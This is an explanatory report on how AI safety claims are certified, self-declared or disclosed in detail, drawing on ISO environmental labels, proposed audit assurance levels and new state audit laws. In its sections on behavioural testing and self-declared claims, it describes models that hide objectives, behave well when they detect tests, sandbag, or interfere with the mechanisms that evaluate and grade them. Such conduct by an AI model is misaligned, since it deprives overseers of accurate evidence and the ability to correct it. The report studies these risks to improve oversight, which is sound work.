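# Certified, self-declared and detailed disclosure of AI model safety

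## Three kinds of safety statement

AI developers publish statements about the safety of their models, covering what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and which protections hinder people who want to use it for harm. Any such statement that can be true or false is a safety claim. People who rely on safety claims, whether as buyers, regulators or people affected by a model, need to know who checked a claim and how much of the evidence they can see.

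A developer could make the claim "this model resists misuse for cyberattacks" in three ways. It could obtain a certificate from an independent body confirming that a named version of the model met a stated standard on a given date. It could simply state the claim in the post announcing the model. Or it could publish detailed test results, including which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they made, how often the model gave working help and which protections were running during the tests.

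Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers made 500 attempts and 12 succeeded. In the chapter, the developer reports a success rate of 2.4% and describes the attempts. In the launch post, it writes that the model "resists misuse", which a reader may find fair or generous. The certifier issues a certificate if its standard sets a limit of 5%, but not if the limit is 1%. A reader who sees only the certificate or the launch post cannot work out the success rate. A reader who sees the rate still has to judge how serious it is, which is hard because an attacker can try many times. If every attempt had the same independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%.

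The certificate contains a certified claim, which an independent body has checked against a stated standard and formally confirmed. The sentence in the launch post is a self-declared claim, which the developer makes on its own authority, with or without published evidence. The chapter is detailed disclosure, a structured report of methods, results and limits that lets readers judge for themselves.

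### Testing, checking and misuse

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and the 500 attempts above are one. An audit is an examination of a developer's claims, records and practices against stated criteria. An auditor of the cyberattack claim might run no new attack at all, and ask instead whether the developer counted every attempt and whether the model it released is the one it tested. Certification comes after work of this sort. ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2023) defines it as "third-party attestation", which means a formal statement from an outside body. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies.)

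First, second and third party are terms from conformity assessment, the demonstration that something meets specified requirements. The first party is the organisation that supplies the product, which for an AI model is the developer. The second party has an interest in the product as a user, such as a customer. A third party is a person or body independent of both. Only a third party can certify a model, however thoroughly the developer or a customer has tested it.

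Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as writing malware or breaking into someone else's network. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, or monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

The example claim that a model "resists misuse" is ambiguous unless the developer explains it further. The model may fail to help an attacker because it lacks the skill, or because safeguards stop it from using a skill it has. A jailbreak can undo the resistance only in the second case, because it cannot give the model a skill it lacks.

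### What developers publish and who reads it

A developer usually introduces a model with a launch post, a short announcement that makes claims about its safety, speed, price and skill. Many developers also publish a system card, a report that describes the model's tests, risks and protections. Some publish much the same report under the name model card. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), treats these cards as a best practice and says companies increasingly publish them to inform users, regulators and outside researchers. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) adds preparedness reports and safety frameworks to these types of document.

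A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It consists mostly of promises, and only the developer's later conduct can show whether it kept them. A system card, by contrast, contains findings about a model that already exists. In a risk report, which is periodic, a developer makes a case for how much risk several of its models pose.

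Readers want different things from these documents. In *AI System Disclosures*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) distinguishes affected people, users, experts, developers and regulators, and expects the content and form of a disclosure to vary with its audience. Some disclosures may stay confidential, such as what a developer tells the government about a large training run. For the general public, NTIA describes a brief, standardised "nutritional label", like those on food, that is easy to compare across models.

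A member of the public is likely to see the cyberattack claim in the launch post or in a news story based on it. A company's purchasing department can keep a certificate on file without judging any test. A researcher can do little with a certificate and needs the methods. Regulators may need both, since they have to decide individual cases and know whether the tests behind a claim were sound.

For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification. They also found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity, which is roughly the choice between a certificate and a detailed disclosure. The supply of outside checks is also limited. ITU lists a nascent reporting culture, limited infrastructure and insufficient legal and technical protection for researchers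 among the obstacles to independent evaluation. These obstacles may help explain why so much of the published record consists of developers' tests of their own models.

### The environmental labelling scheme

Sellers of paper, detergent and steel make environmental statements in the same three forms. A buyer cannot tell a product's environmental effects by looking at it, and the seller has a reason to make them sound better than they are. ISO responded with the ISO 14020 family of standards, which sorts environmental statements by kind and sets rules for each. For many years it numbered the main kinds Type I, Type II and Type III.

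Type I is the ecolabel, which ISO 14024 covers. A third party sets criteria for a category of products, assesses each product against them and licenses the label for those that pass. The criteria cover several attributes across the whole life cycle, from raw materials to disposal. Open Contracting Partnership's *Guide to ecolabels* gives the Nordic Swan and the German Blue Angel as examples. A shopper who sees the Nordic Swan on a bottle of detergent knows that the detergent met the criteria, but the label gives no figures.

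Type II is the self-declared environmental claim, such as "100% recycled paper" on a packet of envelopes, and is covered by ISO 14021. According to the volume on such claims in ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), manufacturers, importers, distributors, retailers and anyone else likely to benefit can make them, in words, symbols or graphics. The company must keep documents that support the claim, but nobody outside the company has to confirm it. Some governments have restricted these claims. CSQA's *Eco-labels* describes an Italian decree that, from 27 September 2026, bans vague environmental claims, as well as labels without independent certification. CSQA is a certification body, so it has a commercial interest in the rule.

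Type III is the environmental product declaration (EPD), which falls under ISO 14025. In an EPD, a steel producer publishes quantities, such as the carbon dioxide emissions of a given amount of steel, and summarises its method, assumptions and data sources. The quantities come from a life cycle assessment, which calculates everything that goes into and comes out of a product, and the potential environmental impacts, from extraction to disposal. Producers in the same category follow common product category rules so that they calculate the same indicators in the same way. ISO's brochure *Environmental labels* compares these declarations to nutrition labels.

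ISO deprecated the type numbers in the 2022 edition of ISO 14020 and removed them from the three standards in 2026. *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026), by EPD International, a company that runs a declaration programme, lists the new terminology first among the significant changes. But ANSI's *ISO 14021:2026, Self-declared Environmental Claims*, which introduces the new edition to American readers, still gives "Type II" as an alternative name. ISO also lists a type beyond the original three, called footprint communications, for figures on a single concern such as climate change. It leaves room for more types.

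No standards body, developer or researcher appears to have sorted claims about AI safety into ISO's three types. The comparison is this report's own explanatory analogy and has no official standing. The closest published work applies environmental methods to the environmental effects of AI. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) argues for using ISO's life cycle method to count the resources that machine-learning models consume. *Right Model, Right Task* (2026) proposes carbon labels for generative AI and would compare two models only if both are capable enough for the task.

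The carbon proposal in *Right Model, Right Task* labels a model together with its task and deployment, and would update the label when the deployment changes. This idea does carry over to safety, because resistance to misuse also depends on the deployment. A model may resist most attackers when it has a filter and account monitoring but very few without them, so a claim about the model alone is incomplete.

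Other features of the environmental scheme fit AI less well. An ecolabel identifies the better products in a category, using what the United Nations Environment Programme calls "environmental leadership criteria", while a safety standard might only set a minimum. AI also has little that corresponds to product category rules. Developers largely choose their own tests, and attack success rates of 2.4% in one system card and 4% in another may come from attacks of quite different strength.

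### Who checked, and what the reader gets

The old numbers name kinds of statement and do not rank them. The levels of Singapore's cybersecurity label for connected devices, by contrast, rise in rigour. Outside checks apply to Type III as well as Type I, so Type III data are not just the manufacturer's figures.

The 2026 edition of ISO 14025, part of ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products*, requires independent verification of both the life cycle data and the finished declaration. An independent verifier may work inside or outside the company, but declarations aimed at consumers require a third party. The Open Contracting Partnership's guide states only that a third party verifies the results, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

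A verifier checks a disclosure without judging the product. It can confirm that a steel producer calculated its emissions correctly even if the emissions are very high, and ISO states that an EPD does not declare a product environmentally preferable. An ecolabel and a third-party-verified EPD are therefore both checked independently, but only the ecolabel gives the reader a conclusion about the product. The words "100% recycled paper" also give the reader a conclusion, but it comes from the company selling the paper rather than an independent body.

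Who checked a safety statement is a separate question from whether it gives a verdict or the evidence. The table shows an AI document for each combination.

| | Checked by the developer only | Checked by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | A sentence in a launch post: "this model resists misuse for cyberattacks" | A certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Gives the evidence | A system card with the developer's own test results | An outside evaluator's published report of its tests on the model |

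The certificate in the upper right is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. According to ITU, it requires an organisation to establish roles, risk processes and continuous improvement in its AI development. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of the auditors. Such a certificate covers how a company manages its AI development, but does not confirm that a particular model resists misuse for cyberattacks. A certifier could confirm that only against a standard that defines what counts as resisting.

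Many system cards disclose detailed information without independent verification, a combination that the ISO family barely covers. A manufacturer that published life cycle figures without independent verification would not have an EPD in ISO's sense, however detailed the figures were. A system card resembles an EPD in form, but it has the same backing only if someone independent of the work has checked the data. Calling system cards "Type III" without this qualification would wrongly imply that many of them had been independently checked.

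Some formats can be used for more than one kind of statement. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a scheme that grades AI products from A to G on transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and robustness, modelled on the energy label on a refrigerator. Companies can use it for self-declaration or third-party certification, so a B might be a developer's opinion of its own product or an independent body's finding, and a buyer cannot tell which from the letter.

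The three tiers overlap in a similar way. A certified claim belongs in the upper right cell. Self-declared claims fill the left column, with or without evidence, and detailed disclosure fills the bottom row, so a developer's own system card is both self-declared and detailed. A single document can also span several cells. A system card may include a confident summary, the developer's tests and a chapter by an outside evaluator, so a reader deciding how far to trust it has to place each claim separately.

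## How third-party certification works

To certify that a model resists misuse for cyberattacks, an independent body would first need a standard that defines resistance and a scope that specifies the model version. It would then need access to the model and the developer's records to test the model and review how the developer had handled it. Someone who took no part in the testing would decide whether the model met the standard, and if it did, the body would publish a certificate. The body would then check whether the certificate still held, a process called surveillance, and would suspend or withdraw it if the claim stopped being true.

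Only parts of this sequence exist for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and found a few early examples of frontier AI auditing but no established practice. The paper defines such auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But their survey is unflattering about evaluators' own work, which makes it easier to believe.

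### From standard to withdrawal

A standard makes a vague claim specific enough for an assessor to check. For "resists misuse", it might list the attacks to try, the skill of the testers, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the US standards agency NIST has a framework for managing AI risk. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) also mentions ISO/IEC 42119, which extends the technical basis for testing across a system's life. None of these sets a highest acceptable success rate for attacks on a frontier model. Without such a limit, an assessor has to judge the model against the developer's own policy or devise a criterion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures, because a company could choose tests it will pass.

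A certificate's scope records which version the assessor examined, in which configuration and on what date. A developer may run one model with different filters, tools, monitoring thresholds and system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's). Brundage and colleagues warn that even relaxing a filter threshold can change how easily people misuse the model. Developers also keep many versions at once, including research models and versions tuned for a single customer. A certificate for the public version with its filter on would not be evidence about the safety of a customer's version with the filter off. Evaluators can already write a precise scope, but have more trouble confirming that the model they tested is the one the public uses.

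Most evaluators in the December 2025 survey had only the access the public has, and a select few had early or privileged access. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to give an outside auditor all materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit. Developers may protect their secrets by restricting note-taking or requiring auditors to read documents on site. A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an assessor can test a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but so far only on small systems that were not in production.

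Assessors with access can test the model and review records. Testing is better developed. Outside evaluators regularly measure dangerous capabilities and increasingly look for tendencies such as deceiving users. They pay much less attention to safeguards, how a company decides on a release and whether it followed its own rules. In one exception, METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk.

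Established certifiers separate the decision to certify from the testing, so that someone with no stake in the testing can refuse a certificate when the evidence is weak. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Under SB 315, the lead auditor both runs the audit and signs to certify its results. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation, but it would not decide individual cases.

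Buyers often find little information about the result. System cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, without giving their names or methods. A useful certificate would state the scope, the standard, the conclusion and how confident the auditor is. A public register would let buyers check that the certificate was still valid.

Surveillance after certification hardly exists either. According to Brundage and colleagues, current assessments are one-off, and companies frequently update their systems afterwards without giving outsiders the access to reassess them. They propose checking each thing as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year and review a system after a release or serious incident, while software would monitor its behaviour continuously. The yearly audit in SB 315 is frequent enough for governance, but a company can release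 several models between two audits.

No body appears to certify the behaviour of frontier models, so there is no certificate to suspend or withdraw. An early draft of SB 813, a California bill, would have required private certifiers to decertify models that no longer met their requirements. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the legislature's digests of successive versions, and the digest of the version that became law no longer mentions that duty.

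### Four things to certify

A certifier can examine a company's management system, its safety practices, a product or agent, or a model's behaviour. A company might describe any of these certifications as "certified AI" on its website, although they assess different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. A certified organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept, so the certificate provides little information about how a model behaves.

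Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both hold the certificate. Each has a written AI policy, a named owner for misuse risk, a procedure for assessing that risk and a yearly review. Each tests its new model with 500 attacks. Alder's model gives working help in 12 of them, and the risk owner accepts the result. Birch's model does so in 200, and its risk owner records the 40% rate, accepts it because a competitor's model does no better, and schedules a review for the spring. An auditor could find that both companies had followed their procedures and confirm both certificates, although attacks succeed almost 17 times as often against Birch's model.

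The certificate still has some value, because a company without such procedures might never have made the 500 attempts, or might have lost the results. But a buyer who wants to know whether attackers can misuse the model needs the success rates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly distinguish responsible AI, which is a matter of internal process, from trustworthy AI, which depends on results that outsiders can verify.

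An audit of safety practices relates more directly to the model. It checks whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework, for instance whether it ran the planned tests before release and whether anyone overrode the result. SB 315 requires this kind of audit. If Birch's framework had set a limit of 5%, the auditor would have to report the release as a deviation, but without a limit there might be nothing to report.

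A product certificate covers a model together with its filters, tools and settings, as one company sells it. Products include agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that insurers could use to offer better terms for audited systems. Singapore's AI Verify links principles to tests and questionnaires. Product certification is separate from model certification because a product can be more or less safe than the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls. Strong controls can also keep a product's risk low even when its model has worrying skills.

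A certificate for a model's behaviour would confirm a claim about what the model does, such as how often it helps an attacker under stated conditions. Many readers probably assume that any AI safety certificate confirms a claim of this kind.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors assessing the same thing can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels do not measure safety, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

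In the table, API access means sending queries to a model through a programming interface, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The last column gives the authors' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Access | Evidence | Confidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of one system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming and some interviews, over weeks or a few months | No glaring problems found; the auditor largely trusts the company's statements | Achievable now |
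| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | A sample of the company's tests run again, extensive red-teaming and interviews across departments, over months | Finds negligence and selective reporting; assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | Automated monitoring over several years; review of major decisions as they happen | Finds most concealment, but may miss very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
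| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and physical sites, open to several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware tests and rewards for whistleblowers | Holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

The cyberattack claim shows what each level adds. Suppose the developer reports 12 successes in 500 attempts. At AAL-1, the auditor runs some attacks but largely trusts the developer's account of the 500. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of them and inspects logs, so it has a fair chance of discovering if the developer made 900 attempts and reported only the most favorable 500. It could still miss a second version of the model that the developer kept out of its records. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine every system and track how much computing power the company uses, which makes a large training run hard to hide. At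 AAL-4, the auditor also accounts for the possibility that the company has tampered with the monitoring.

The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. Most outside assessments, which rely on public access, fall short of AAL-1. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates that an AAL-2 audit should be feasible by now, though this does not mean that anyone has completed one.

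An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain. The levels are also an untested proposal. Nobody has yet audited the same company at two levels to show how many more problems the deeper audit finds.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. The paper suggests that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A company buying a customer-service chatbot would have little use for it.

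### What tests of behaviour can support

Most evidence about a model's behaviour comes from giving it inputs and examining its outputs. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this evidence cannot support some of the claims now expected of developers, including the absence of hidden objectives, resistance to the early steps towards a loss of human control, and limits on catastrophic capability.

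Their argument rests on the difficulty of proving an absence. Imagine a model that pursues a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it detects a test, and another that has no hidden objective at all. Both produce the same test record, so the record cannot reveal which one the assessor has. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. If H is the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective and E is a clean test record, then

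P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

If the models with and without the hidden objective both always pass, the bracketed fraction comparing their test records equals 1. The odds after the tests are then the same as before, whether the assessor ran 50 tests or 50,000.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. They also examine 21 laws, policies and other instruments for an "audit gap", the difference between the access that the accepted evidence seems to presuppose and the access that independent verifiers actually get. Each of the seven instruments they examine most closely has this gap for at least one of its claims. Their coding depends partly on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments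 against the primary text.

Under this argument, behavioural tests can still support many claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept them for bias, for robustness within specified bounds and for showing that a model has a given capability. Tests can also support a bounded version of the cyberattack claim. With 12 successes in 500 independent attempts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 4%. A certifier whose standard allowed 5% could certify the model on that evidence, but only for attacks like those in the test.

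It is harder to certify that a model lacks the skill to help with cyberattacks. Testers may not know how to draw the skill out, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A certificate that reports how often attacks succeeded is therefore better supported than one that declares a skill absent.

One reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that real models do not conceal their objectives perfectly. If a model revealed a hidden objective in 1% of tests, independently each time, 500 tests would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of exposing it. But an assessor does not know the true rate, and it may be falling. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that frontier systems are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and that METR no longer considers testing before deployment sufficient on its own.

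A better approach is to certify the controls on a model's deployment, which doesn't require showing that the model has no bad objectives. Researchers in AI control design deployments that limit harm even if the model has such objectives, for example by restricting its permissions and having a separate system review its actions. Assessors can test these controls by substituting a model instructed to attack them, so the result does not depend on the original model behaving honestly. They could then certify that the controls stopped a stated share of the attacks.

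Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits risk only while the controls hold, and that legal texts often require information about the model itself. The first point is right, since controls do nothing once someone has stolen the model. The second is less convincing, at least for Illinois's SB 315, which requires a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and manages risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law's sections on safety frameworks and audits do not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, and a description of tested controls would seem to fit them well.

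A certifier should certify only tested behaviour or controls that testers have attacked, and should refuse to certify that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu hope that evidence from inside models will eventually support stronger claims. One source of such evidence is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

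In one proposed pilot, an outside verifier would check three kinds of internal evidence inside a secure enclave and publish the outcome even if the check failed. Two of these, probes and small-scale activation patching, are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Activation patching alters parts of a model's internal activity to find out which of them produce a behaviour, and full patching is not yet practical on models of 405 billion parameters or more. The third kind of evidence, which compares the model before and after safety training, is not yet practical either because it requires access to the base model. The pilot's proposers also concede that a probe can give reproducible results without having found the mechanism that matters, and that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe.

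### What developers must do and what they have promised

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois went further than California and New York, the two states with earlier laws of this kind, by requiring a yearly independent audit. The law otherwise largely follows theirs, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

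The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these conditions, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result.

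The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls" and leaves developers some discretion over redactions. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists civil penalties for violations but no private right to sue.

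The audit compares a developer's safety practices with a framework that the developer wrote. The Act requires the framework to cover topics such as capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A developer with loose thresholds could follow them and receive a clean report.

The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Read literally, this means the auditor's remit includes some of a developer's public safety claims. But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A claim that a model resists requests for help with an ordinary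 hacking campaign would mostly fall outside this definition.

The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if it requires third-party audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

The main federal commitment so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. A signatory that dropped its auditor would break a public promise and could be embarrassed, but it would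 face no penalty under the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to it whether or not others followed. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company could see decisions as they happen, one of the things that distinguishes AAL-3 from a short visit. The level of assurance will depend above all on whether the evaluators can examine any system they choose and publish findings that the company dislikes. Without a standard and a formal decision, their work would be continuous assessment rather than certification.

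### Licensed verification organisations

Some reformers want governments to license private bodies that would assess AI developers under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar arrangement. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, while private auditing without public oversight could create only the appearance of compliance. Delegating too much can also be dangerous. In their account of the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that relied too much on self-certification.

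California has adopted a version of the idea in SB 813. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, names the organisation Fathom as the source of the bill. The design changed substantially in the legislature. In an early draft, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified acceptable, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting autonomously.

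A later version would have had a new state commission set the standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes two sets in that version, one to test whether a system met California's legal requirements and a more advanced one to identify systems that substantially exceeded them. The second set resembles an ecolabel because it would have rewarded better products as well as excluding bad ones.

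LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records the governor's approval of the final bill on 9 September 2026. The final digest no longer mentions a commission. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, has until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". It must also convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation must report annually, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

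The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says that the law takes effect on 1 January. Organisations that assess companies will have to show that they have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from those companies. The working groups have not yet helped identify the standards, so nobody can say how demanding an assessment will be.

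The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, based on the bill's text as of March 2026, lists enrolment of auditors, a ban on conflicts of interest and a channel for reporting misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an even earlier version, describes minimum standards for audits under other state laws. A buyer can use a registry to check who the auditor is, but not whether a particular model has passed an assessment.

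Developers would have had a strong reason to join the early version of the scheme. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to rebut this. The protection applied only if the certificate was in force at the time of the injury, which gave developers a reason to keep it valid. But developers might have sought out the most lenient certifier, especially if they were paying, and obtained the legal protection without making their models much safer. The early digest reproduced by CalMatters includes the presumption of reasonable care, but the digest of the enacted version does not mention it.

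Without that protection, the benefits of joining are mostly commercial. Insurers might offer better terms for an audited model, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their own purchasing. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer one that a designated organisation has assessed.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the present market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors' opinions do not prove that a certificate would raise a company's sales or value. But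 the survey suggests that some investors would welcome an assessment by someone more capable.

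## How self-declared claims work

Most of what the public knows about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that build them. A developer can test a model months before its release and has training records, usage logs and unreleased versions that outsiders rarely see.

A developer can also publish a self-declared claim on launch day. In 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two more models over roughly the same period. An assessment on that scale before every launch would either delay the launch or describe an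 older model.

On many subjects, a developer has no standard to certify against. For instance, no standards body has defined how to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so Anthropic wrote its own threshold. Sellers of much simpler products have also relied on self-declaration. Makers of appliances with the US Energy Star label did so until 2011.

The developer benefits from a good result, and its tests may also be less reliable than it thinks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic discloses that AI systems have tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate and grade models. The company adds that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. An honest developer could therefore publish a false claim if a model had distorted the test.

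### Making a claim checkable

Suppose Alder, the invented company whose model gave working help in 12 of 500 attacks, announces, "Our model is safe against misuse." Nobody can check this claim, because Alder could defend it whatever happened. If a criminal used the model to write ransomware, Alder might reply that the claim covered only biological weapons, a newer version, or the version with a filter. Each row of the table adds a detail that rules out one such reply.

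| Part of the claim | Alder's wording | Reply it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of misuse | "working help with a cyberattack" | "We meant a different harm." |
| Model version | "Alder 3.1" | "That was an older model." |
| Safeguards | "with the input filter and account monitoring on" | "That customer had turned the filter off." |
| Type of attacker | "security professionals who can send prompts but cannot alter the model" | "We never claimed to stop experts." |
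| Test | "500 attempts of up to two hours each" | "Our testing was extensive." |
| Result | "12 successes, or 2.4%" | "Attacks rarely succeed." |
| Date | "2 to 13 March 2026" | "It was true when we tested it." |
| Limits | "English only; one account per attacker; no customised versions" | "The test covered everything that matters." |

The finished claim would read: "From 2 to 13 March 2026, security professionals made 500 attempts, of up to two hours each, to get Alder 3.1 to give working help with a cyberattack. They succeeded 12 times (2.4%). The input filter and account monitoring were on, and the testers could send prompts but not alter the model. We tested only in English, with one account per attacker, and did not test customised versions."

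This version sounds less reassuring than the original, which may be why launch posts seldom look like it. But a researcher could now try to repeat the test, and a company whose customers write in Portuguese would know that the result doesn't cover them. The claim is still self-declared and Alder could still have invented the numbers, though others could now detect a lie or a mistake.

Alder should also state in advance what result would change its conclusion. Developers often leave this out even when they are otherwise careful. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic specified the attacker, the capability and its own doubt. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

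For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use the model on research tasks, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at thezvi, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it. Unless that score is specified, a developer can decide that each new score is still low enough.

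### Absolute and comparative claims

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI and separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two. Alder's evidence is the 500 attempts. The argument is that the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers Alder's customers will face, so real attackers should succeed no more often. Alder never stated this argument, and it is the weakest part of the case.

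The paper sorts claims into three types, which can overlap. An assertion-based claim might be that Alder 3.1 refuses requests to write ransomware. A constraint-based claim might be that the model stays below a 5% success rate while its filter is on. A capability-based claim might be that the model cannot find an unknown flaw in a widely used browser. As with certificates, the claim that a model lacks a skill is the hardest to support.

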